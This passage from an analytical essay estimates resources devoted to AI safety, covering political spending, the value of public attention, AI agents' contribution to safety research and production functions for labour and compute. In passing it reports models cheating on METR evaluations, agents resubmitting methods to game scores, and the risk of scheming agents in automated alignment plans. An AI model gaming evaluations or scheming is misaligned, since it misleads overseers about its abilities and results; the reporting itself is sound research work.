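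Bores lost, but his defeat may not have reduced attention to AI, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If he is right, opponents' money paid for some of the attention, which is another reason not to assume that a total for AI safety spending already includes the cost of attention.

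Public hostility may also have changed how the industry spent its money. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, but that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. If this made them more cautious, attention helped the supporters of regulation, as the condition view would predict.

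Anthropic's donation to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of Public First, is easier to classify. Transformer reported in March 2026 that the company had given $20 million. Sledge says Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the money on elections, so it shouldn't overlap with the $79 million. He also cites a Reuters report from July about a $20 million donation, which may be a second gift. An analyst should check whether it is before recording either $20 million or $40 million.

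| Item | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | Money, in the year the group spends it |
| Public First's $15 million for Bores | Money |
| Anthropic employees' $401,250 in gifts to four candidates' campaigns | Money, for the share of each campaign that concerns AI risk |
| Unpaid canvassing for those candidates | Labour, for the same share |
| Leading the Future's spending | A separate list of opposing effort |
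| Poll results and data-centre votes | A separate note on attention |

Some people will dispute the entries for Public First, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. An analyst can give the total with and without them. Public First's $15 million and a single $20 million gift come to about 2% of the amount on Manifund's list, so including them hardly changes the total.

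### How many readers equal one committed person

Rethink Priorities made a rare attempt to set an exchange rate between attention and people in its 2024 survey of effective altruism leaders. It asked how many people would have to hear about the movement in reasonable depth, for example by reading a long article, for that to be as good as the movement gaining 1,000 highly engaged members.

Rethink Priorities gives a median answer of 1 million and concludes that one highly engaged member is worth roughly 10,000 people reached. But 1 million divided by 1,000 is 1,000, so either the ratio or the median is wrong by a factor of ten.

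The scoring table values a full-time worker at $100,000 a year. If a highly engaged member's work is worth the same, each person reached is worth $10 at a ratio of 10,000 people reached to one such member, or $100 at 1,000 to 1. At $100, reading one article would count as much as a year of active support does in the same table. That seems too high, but it doesn't show which number Rethink Priorities got wrong.

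Respondents had to assume that no readers would become highly engaged. That assumption excludes most of attention's value as a forecast and leaves the value of a better-informed public in itself. Some respondents found the question difficult, and their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Respondents were also considering effective altruism as a whole rather than AI safety.

A single rate per reader would be doubtful even if everyone agreed on the number, because it matters who the readers are. In the same survey, the median respondent considered outreach to current policymakers five times as valuable as outreach to undergraduates at top universities, and outreach to sympathetic people in the media 5.5 times as valuable. Some of those present worked in communications, which may have raised these figures.

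### One resignation post at six prices

Coxon's post shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The calculations below use the 115 million views that Axios reported. The advertising rate, shares of viewers and reading time are assumptions, and a year of work counts as $100,000.

| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's time | One week of work | $2,000 |
| Advertising | $5 per thousand views | $575,000 |
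| Supporters, low estimate | 0.01% of viewers at $100 each | $1.15 million |
| Informed readers | 1% of viewers, at 10,000 to one committed person | $11.5 million |
| Viewers' time | 30 seconds per view, or 461 years of full-time work | $46 million |
| Supporters, high estimate | 1% of viewers at $100 each | $115 million |

The high estimate for supporters is 200 times the advertising value and 57,500 times the value of Coxon's time. The results also depend on when the views are counted. According to paddo, the post had 169 million views by 13 September, and using that count would raise every figure except the first by 47%.

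The low estimate for supporters is more plausible than the high one. Rethink Priorities mentions about 19 million visitors to the main effective altruism websites over the years, and Todd estimated 7,400 active members in 2021. That is one active member for every 2,600 visitors, or 0.04%. The figures come from different years, and becoming an active member takes more commitment than supporting a cause. But visitors to such a website are usually more interested than people who scroll past a post, and one person can account for several views. The new supporters may also lose interest quickly, and if they stay active for only a month, the low estimate falls to about $96,000.

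The advertising value is also flawed because no advertiser could have bought the same message. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. That probably made his warning more credible. The shares he gave up may have been worth a lot, but their value doesn't belong in the total, for the same reason that a nonprofit researcher's forgone wage doesn't.

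View counts are also a poor measure of usefulness. Paddo reports that Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI, which implies about 6 million views for Leike. At the same advertising rate, Leike's post was worth $30,000. But it gave the public specific evidence that a safety team had struggled to get compute, which may have been more useful to somebody writing a law than a general warning.

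A resource total should include only the $2,000 for Coxon's time, because that is the work somebody did. The other figures could appear in a dated note on attention, along with polls, votes and any hearings or bills that follow. For each, the note should record what about AI concerned people and whether they wanted more or less regulation.

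## Counting research done by AI systems

A headcount of safety researchers leaves out the work that AI systems do. Companies and nonprofits now use agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by writing code, running it and reading the results. *Athanor* (2026), a paper on a system of agents that train other models, describes AI as writing most of the code at the companies that build it and doing a growing share of their research.

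Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These figures cover AI development as a whole, so applying the 26% to Anthropic's safety teams would be a guess.

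Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring AI's share of research and development, how well people oversee agents, and how a company allocates its compute. If labs reported compute use and AI's share of research and development separately for safety and other work, an analyst would have most of the data needed to calculate a total.

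### One analysis counted four ways

Suppose a safety researcher wants an analysis that would take her 40 hours, and an agent can do it for $50. She spends 5 hours checking each result and accepts 60% of them. When she rejects one, she does the analysis herself. If she costs $269,000 a year, like the nonprofit researcher described earlier, an hour of her time costs about $130.

| Method | Formula | Hours | Dollars |
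|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | use of the model × price | – | $50 |
| Human-equivalent hours | hours a person would need | 40 | $5,200 |
| Rise in staff output | hours without AI − hours with AI | 19 | $2,470 |
| Accepted results | acceptance rate × hours a person would need | 24 | $3,120 |

The rise in staff output comes from the time she saves. She always spends 5 hours checking, and in 40% of cases she spends another 40 hours doing the analysis by hand. That averages 21 hours, which is 19 fewer than the 40 she would spend if she did every analysis by hand.

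Across a whole staff, the usual measure is uplift, the ratio of output with AI to output without it. The labour that AI adds is then

number of staff × (uplift − 1).

If analyses like this one used to take half the researcher's time, work that once took her 80 hours now takes 61. Her uplift is 80 ÷ 61, or 1.31.

The accepted results come to 5 hours more than the rise in output because that total doesn't subtract the 5 hours she spent checking. If she had accepted fewer than one result in eight, checking would have taken more time than the agent saved her.

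The largest figure is 104 times the smallest. The $50 is a cost of the agent's work, and the other figures are estimates of what that work produced. A total that counts research at its cost should include the $50 and the researcher's own time, which her salary already covers.

### The hours a person would have needed

Counting human-equivalent hours requires an estimate of how long each task would take a person. METR, the nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, makes such estimates to measure how long a task an agent can handle. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve relating task length to an agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

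METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about a task than somebody who does similar work every day. If the researcher would need only 25 hours for her analysis, the agent would save her 10 hours instead of 19, since checking would still take 5.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, as Metavert points out in *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR couldn't settle on an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

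A 40-hour analysis was therefore well outside the range METR could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of the new tasks, models designed new tests of AI and METR's staff scored them, but found none of them useful.

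A time horizon measures ability, so it can't show how much work agents have done. A model with a 16-hour horizon may have completed a million tasks or none. A time horizon is also a poor guide to how often a researcher will accept an agent's work, because most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

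Running an agent again after a failure often doesn't help. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If an analysis is rejected, the researcher in the example may have good reason to do it herself instead of spending another $50 on a new run.

### The rise in staff output

METR has run two randomised trials with experienced software developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

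The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR reported in February 2026 that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for the other 47. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR believes these estimates are too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial's data also predate the models people were using in late 2026.

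Surveys give higher figures. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they had the first trial in mind.

Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026, and their median estimate was four times as much output. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

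Another approach starts from the amount of code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), in an analysis for METR, assumes that coding takes half of a researcher's time and that AI doesn't help with the rest. Eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research under the square-root rule mentioned earlier. His central estimate is 2.5 times.

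Others at METR disagree with him. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines to do the same thing, and half of the resulting code has little value, useful code has risen only 2.7-fold. The same calculation then gives an uplift of 1.6.

| Evidence | Uplift | Labour added to a field of 500 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | 0.84 | −80 |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 1.22 | 110 |
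| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4 to 2 | 200 to 500 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 750 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 1,500 |

For late 2026, a figure between 1.4 and 2.5 seems easiest to defend, because the trials are old and Anthropic itself considers 4 too high. Even that range adds between 200 and 750 researchers. An uplift of 2 means that the same people work twice as fast. This isn't quite the same as doubling the workforce, because new people would bring their own ideas but also repeat some of each other's work.

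None of these estimates is specific to safety research. The closest evidence comes from METR, which analysed the work of seven of its technical staff with Anthropic's coding agent in January 2026 and estimated that their tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The author believes the gain in overall productivity was much smaller. The 40-hour analysis shows how this can happen. When the agent succeeds, the researcher spends 5 hours instead of 40, an eightfold saving, but her uplift is only 1.31 because some analyses fail and half her work is of other kinds.

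METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company. It concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding is also about the models' capabilities, and safety research may have sped up by more or less.

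### How much of the work people accept

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents match or beat a human professional on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects, and later models have done much better.

Freelance projects are a poor proxy for safety research, but the 40-hour analysis shows how much the acceptance rate matters. If the researcher accepted only 2.5% of the results, the agent would produce, on average, 1 hour's worth of accepted work and take 5 hours of her time to check. If she accepted 40%, it would produce an average of 16 hours' worth and save her 11 hours after checking.

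At Anthropic, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. At that rate the agent would save about 25 hours. However, Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded.

Other evaluations of AI research also differ in how results are judged. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) groups earlier systems partly by whether their results received an automatic score, blind peer review, or review that wasn't blind. An analyst who counts accepted results should record how they were judged, because 100 results that passed an automatic test may include few that another researcher would build on.

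### Agents as alignment researchers

Anthropic researchers have run two experiments in which AI agents worked on alignment problems from the first idea to the final result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This resembles the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

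Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At eight hours a day and $130 an hour, the two researchers' time would cost about $14,600, so the agents cost more but reached a much higher score.

It's hard to convert 800 agent-hours into human-equivalent hours because nobody knows how long people would need to reach 0.97. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but several agents may also try the same idea.

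The number of accepted results depends on the test. Import AI (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. One of the agents' methods made no measurable difference when the team tried it in Anthropic's production training. An analyst would count several results if the test were beating the human score on the original problem, but none if it were improving a real product.

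The second experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten problems, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For each problem, five agents proposed training methods and tested them on a small model for up to 48 hours. In all ten cases, the top method also reduced the problem on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used.

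Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven of these problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers had only one attempt. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised it.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model queries, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 that one researcher would earn in eight hours. The $4 rate excludes the cost of the chips the agents used to train the small models. The $22 rate in the earlier experiment included such costs, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

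The agents produced 1,601 methods. If each counted as eight hours of human work, they would add up to 12,800 hours, or about six FTE. But Chen and colleagues selected only ten, one for each problem. They also excluded 39 for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. A human researcher's discarded ideas don't count as extra labour, so crediting agents with a day's work for every failed attempt would be misleading.

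Agents may also be able to improve larger models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test of the same ten problems. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents in this experiment. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports the opposite for creating new benchmarks, where people still played a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible because Chen's agents already had benchmarks to aim at, whereas somebody creating a benchmark has to decide what is worth measuring. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which is consistent with this explanation. The costs and success rates in the Anthropic experiments therefore apply to problems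 with a reliable automatic score and may not hold for the rest of safety research.

### Compute, labour and falling prices

An AI agent's compute produces its labour, so a total that includes both counts the same thing twice. For the experiment by Wen and colleagues, valuing 800 agent-hours at $130 each and adding the $18,000 spent on the agents would give $122,000, almost seven times the actual cost.

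Double counting is easier when the figures come from different sources. An analyst who has counted the chips that a lab's safety team uses has already counted any agents running on them. The accepted results that agents produce for a team's researchers are part of those researchers' uplift, so a total shouldn't include both.

An agent's experiments can cost more than running the agent. The *Athanor* system gives each of its four agents a machine with eight chips. If the chips were H100s rented at the market rate, each machine would cost about $24 an hour, six times as much as the queries of one of Chen's agents.

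Falling prices cause a different problem, because the dollar total for AI labour can shrink while its output grows. Suppose safety researchers pay for 10,000 of the $50 analyses this year. Next year the price falls to $10 and they pay for 30,000. Their spending falls by 40%, from $500,000 to $300,000, while the number of accepted analyses triples from 6,000 to 18,000.

As with compute, a donor who pays for more of these analyses can still measure effort in dollars, but someone planning to do them by hand needs to know how many analyses the agents do. The 18,000 accepted analyses would have taken people 720,000 hours, so she would be joining a field in which agents do the work of about 346 people.

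Valuing the accepted hours at a fixed wage would keep the two years comparable, but it would exaggerate what the work is worth, because when work becomes cheap, people order things they would never have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that would have taken a person four years, according to the engineer overseeing it. At the safety researcher's rate, that is more than $1 million of labour. But Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it presumably didn't think they were worth paying a person to make.

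The dollar total should count the AI systems' running cost only once. A separate column can show the accepted hours minus the time spent checking, for comparing one year with another.

### Human checking as the new limit

As Claude writes more code, Anthropic reports, reviewing that code has become a bottleneck. When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts set the overall pace. For research that people have to check,

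accepted results = (hours available for checking ÷ hours to check one result) × acceptance rate.

Suppose 500 safety researchers each use a fifth of their time to check analyses like the one in the example. They can check 41,600 a year and will accept about 25,000, which would have taken 480 people a year to do by hand. Running the agents costs $2.1 million. Spending another $2 million on agents would add nothing, because nobody would have time to check the extra results. But if each check took four hours instead of five, the same researchers could accept a quarter more analyses, which would have taken another 120 people a year to do by hand.

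AI can do part of the checking. Anthropic estimates that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than it would have taken to come up with those methods themselves. However, they expect some future ideas to be hard to verify.

Checking results is least reliable where there is no automatic score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that flawed human judgement can let an agent's errors pass on such problems. The count would then include some wrong results.

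### Labour that AI may do later

AI agents may soon do far more research than they do now. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If neglectedness depends on the effort that others will invest in future, as 80,000 Hours defines it, this AI research labour should arguably make AI safety less neglected today. If it will amount to ten times all other effort and can simply be added to it, then under logarithmic returns an extra hour of work would be worth an eleventh as much as it would be without the AI labour.

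This argument is convincing for work that agents will soon be able to do and that can wait. Suppose the 40-hour analysis is worth $10,000 to the field today, and there is a 70% chance that an agent will do it in a year if no person does it first. Otherwise nobody will ever do it. If a year's delay would cost 30% of its value, doing it by hand now is worth

30% × $10,000 + 70% × $3,000 = $5,100.

That is slightly less than the $5,200 it costs, so the researcher should probably work on something else.

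Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which people and agents work out how to align the next generation of agents, which then help with the generation after that. The plan requires that the first agents aren't scheming, meaning secretly working towards goals of their own. People have to establish this beforehand and can't leave it to those agents, because they would need to trust the agents already.

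The extra labour may also go mostly to making AI more capable, since companies decide what their agents work on. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some serious failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, so testing a fix could take many long runs. If alignment does lag, automation would leave safety researchers less time to deal with more dangerous systems.

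Some work becomes more valuable if a lot of AI labour is expected soon. Suppose a researcher spends 200 hours building a tool that cuts the time to check an analysis from five hours to three. If AI agents do only 50 analyses, the tool saves 100 hours and wasn't worth building. If they do 10,000, it saves 20,000 hours.

Expected AI labour lowers the value of some projects and raises the value of others, so no single correction to neglectedness can be right for all of them. An analyst should leave this expected labour out of the 2026 total, like a donor's unpaid pledge, and forecast it separately. Someone choosing a project can then ask whether AI agents are likely to do it soon, and how much would be lost by waiting for them.

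## Combining inputs that depend on one another

Once safety researchers have no time to check more analyses, extra spending on AI agents raises the field's resource total without raising its output.

The most serious objection to any single total is that the inputs depend on one another. Adding them up assumes that each can replace the others at a fixed rate, so that enough of the rest can always make up for a shortage of one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that "problems need a portfolio of skills", and that a person choosing a career should ask whether she can fill a gap, not how useful people are in general.

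The objection also applies to inputs other than skills. Researchers who study large models need chips and sometimes a company's permission, and neither is any use without researchers. Large groups also need managers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that progress could be limited even with millions of virtual researchers, because somebody has to divide up their work, coordinate it and recombine the results. A resource total would include the cost of the coordinators but wouldn't show how much everyone else's work depends on them.

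The objection would hold even with more accurate prices, because an analyst could value every input correctly on the day she measured it and still get a misleading sum.

### Production functions

A production function is a formula for calculating the amount of output from the amounts of inputs. There are three common ones, shown here for labour (L) and compute (K) with equal weights.

The Cobb-Douglas function multiplies the inputs:

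output = √(L × K).

Someone at 80,000 Hours once considered a rule for combining funding and talent. Under it, output is zero if either input is missing, but more of one can always make up for having less of the other.

With fixed proportions, nothing can make up for a shortage. If each unit of labour needs four units of compute,

output = the smaller of L and K ÷ 4.

Kwa compares inputs that depend on one another in this way to left and right shoes, and easily interchangeable inputs to butter and margarine.

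The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function covers everything in between:

output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a buyer who wants the most output for her money will use about σ% more compute per unit of labour. At σ = 0 she must use the inputs in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, and as σ grows without limit it approaches a simple sum. A resource total is therefore the extreme case in which the inputs are perfect substitutes.

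Suppose a field has 100 units of labour, and its compute rises from 400 units to 1,600.

| Rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with 1 unit of labour worth 4 of compute | 800 | 2,000 | +150% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 200 | 400 | +100% |
| CES with σ = 0.5 | 160 | 188 | +18% |
| Fixed proportions, 4 to 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

Each rule has its own units, so only changes in output can be compared across rules. With σ = 0.5, even unlimited compute would raise output to no more than 200, because labour would limit it. The rule in 80,000 Hours' scoring table, which keeps only the largest input, would give a fourfold increase. With fixed proportions, output depends on the scarcest input.

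### The exchange rate moves

Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, one more unit of labour is worth K ÷ L units of compute, which is 4 before the increase and 16 after it. Before the increase, adding either one unit of labour or four of compute would raise output from 200 to about 201. Afterwards, adding either one unit of labour or 16 of compute would raise it from 400 to about 402. The analyst's rate of 4 was correct when she chose it, but is no longer correct after the increase in compute.

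Updating the rate to 16 units of compute per unit of labour doesn't help, because the new total is then 3,200, four times the old one, although output has only doubled.

The error matters most to somebody deciding what to contribute. Suppose each doubling of output produces the same amount of progress on the problem. The table shows the value of another unit of each input after the increase in compute, as a percentage of its value before.

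| Rule | Next unit of labour | Next unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 40% | 40% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 100% | 25% |
| CES with σ = 0.5 | 118% | 7% |

If σ is 0.5, the new compute has made a researcher 18% more useful, but she would think it had made her 60% less useful if she relied on the sum. The difference is even greater with fixed proportions, because one more unit of labour alone would have added nothing before compute increased but now adds 1% to output.

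Under Cobb-Douglas, the value of another researcher depends on how much labour the field already has and not on its compute. Someone joining the field or donating compute could therefore use a count of the input they are adding, without needing a total across all inputs.

### When one index is legitimate

Economists know of two conditions under which a single number can stand for several inputs. John Hicks's condition is that the inputs' relative prices stay fixed. Wassily Leontief's is that the trade-off among them doesn't depend on anything outside the group.

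Hicks's condition works because people can exchange one input for another. The field with fixed proportions has 100 units of labour and 1,600 of compute, which is far more compute than it can use. If it can sell 600 units of compute and hire 150 units of labour at the old price of four units of compute per unit of labour, it will have 250 units of labour and 1,000 of compute. Its output will then be 250 instead of 100, an increase of 150%, which matches the increase in the sum. Under Cobb-Douglas, the same exchange raises output from the original 200 to 500, also an increase of 150%. However poorly one input substitutes for another, the sum tracks output as long as prices stay the same, the field can trade freely, and doubling every input doubles output.

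Hicks's condition, that relative prices stay fixed, roughly holds within a single year for what safety organisations buy on the open market, but not over several years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly and wages don't. The rise in H100 rents in early 2026 also broke the condition, by making compute more expensive relative to wages. The condition can't cover model access, because nobody sells it, and it usually fails for donated chip time, because the group that receives it can't exchange it for a researcher.

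Leontief's condition fails when access changes how many chips a team would trade for another researcher. A team that has a model's weights can use more chips to study the model's internal activity. Without the weights, those chips are much less useful, so the team would give up more of them for another researcher. No index of people and chips alone can be right for both situations. Leaving access out of the total and adjusting tractability for it, as advised earlier, is therefore exact only if losing access makes people and chips less useful by the same percentage.

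Cunningham and colleagues rely on a similar condition when they combine human researchers, AI agents and compute for experiments into one index of research effort. They assume that all three interact with existing progress in the same way. Their index doesn't use fixed exchange rates, though. It combines growth rates:

growth in effort = the sum of each input's share of spending × its growth.

Suppose a field spends 90% of its money on labour and 10% on compute. If labour grows by 10% and chip-hours by 50%, effort grows by 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. The analyst updates the shares every year, so the exchange rates between labour and compute can change.

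This measures growth better than a fixed-rate sum, but it works only if buyers choose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want. If they choose badly, their spending shares reflect only how useful they believe each input to be. A nonprofit's spending is even less informative when much of its compute is free.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of how easily compute and labour can replace each other in research at leading AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI without more chips. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the years they list for the four companies add up to 25.

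Their method uses the definition of σ. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should use more compute per employee, and the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other:

log(compute ÷ staff) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant.

They estimated this first for the raw amount of research compute, then for the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could run. These experiments are close in size to the company's largest training runs, so each one takes more compute as models grow.

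| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value an elasticity of substitution can take. In the worked example, quadrupling compute would almost triple output if σ = 2.58 and leave it unchanged if σ = 0.

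The estimates disagree because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, but a frontier model takes 100 times as much compute to train. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much. If wages stay the same and a company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute, it may be replacing people with cheap compute, which suggests a high σ, or paying more for experiments it can't do without, which suggests a low σ.

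Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The data are better for raw compute. But if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ, and the adjustment lowered it from 2.58 to about zero.

That result would also mean that Leontief's condition fails. Suppose there are 100 units of labour and 400 of compute, σ is 0.5, and each experiment takes one unit of compute. A unit of labour is then worth 16 units of compute. If frontier models become four times as large, the same compute runs only 100 experiments, and a unit of labour is worth 4 units of compute. An index of labour and compute would therefore have to include the size of the largest models, even though no safety researcher controls it.

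The data are too weak to settle the matter. Staff numbers include people in operations and product teams, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The biggest problem is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assume was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they acknowledge that their estimate for experiments could be badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so that version's close fit, which explains 98% of the variation, is less impressive than it looks.

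They say all their checks gave similar results, but one check gave a σ of 0.89 for raw compute. That would make compute and labour mild complements instead of strong substitutes, and it is close enough to 1 to be consistent with Cobb-Douglas. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Later work

Most later papers assume a value of σ or borrow one. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use Cobb-Douglas as a baseline and guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Doubling compute then raises research effort by 59%, and doubling labour raises it by 26%. Kwa cites a different guess by Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for the speed of labour and 0.45 for compute. With those exponents, making researchers twice as fast raises output by 46%, and doubling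 compute raises it by 37%. So people who agree on σ can still disagree about which input matters more.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. This simplification is reasonable if compute is the main bottleneck. A resource total calculated the same way would leave out researcher time.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses σ = 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The figure comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, not new data on AI companies. Compute also means something different in Tadepalli's model, where it covers running AI systems that do researchers' tasks but not the experiments they need.

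Kwa infers from the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic that σ between coding and other research work is at least 0.5. This limit does not apply to σ between labour and compute. Assuming researchers used to spend half their time coding, code output could at most have doubled if the two kinds of work had to go in fixed proportions. With σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would have required AI to make coding about 114 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. The limit would be lower if much of the new code is padding.

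Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) starts from estimates for the wider economy, which correspond to values of σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. With equal weights and a balanced starting point, it implies that unlimited labour could speed up AI progress only about sixfold without more compute. Davidson considers that ceiling too low, because researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. His best guess corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1.

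He also doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. He argues that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of these experiments that the world's chips could run fell. If that number did fall, Whitfill and Wu are wrong to assume it is constant.

A commenter on Davidson's post objected that you can't tell from σ which input is scarce today, so a ceiling calculated from it depends on the starting balance of inputs, which analysts usually just assume. If one slow researcher were the only person working on AI, the same formula would imply that adding billions of brilliant colleagues could speed up progress only about fourfold, which is absurd.

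AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck. They also thought that abundant AI labour could get much more insight out of the same compute. Those answers fit a σ between 0 and 1 but don't narrow it down further.

Better evidence would come from experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they achieve. A funder of safety research could do this on a small scale by using a lottery to decide how much compute each successful applicant gets. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the two inputs are equally important and doubling both would double progress, the answers should look like this:

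| Rule | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +50% | +50% | +100% |
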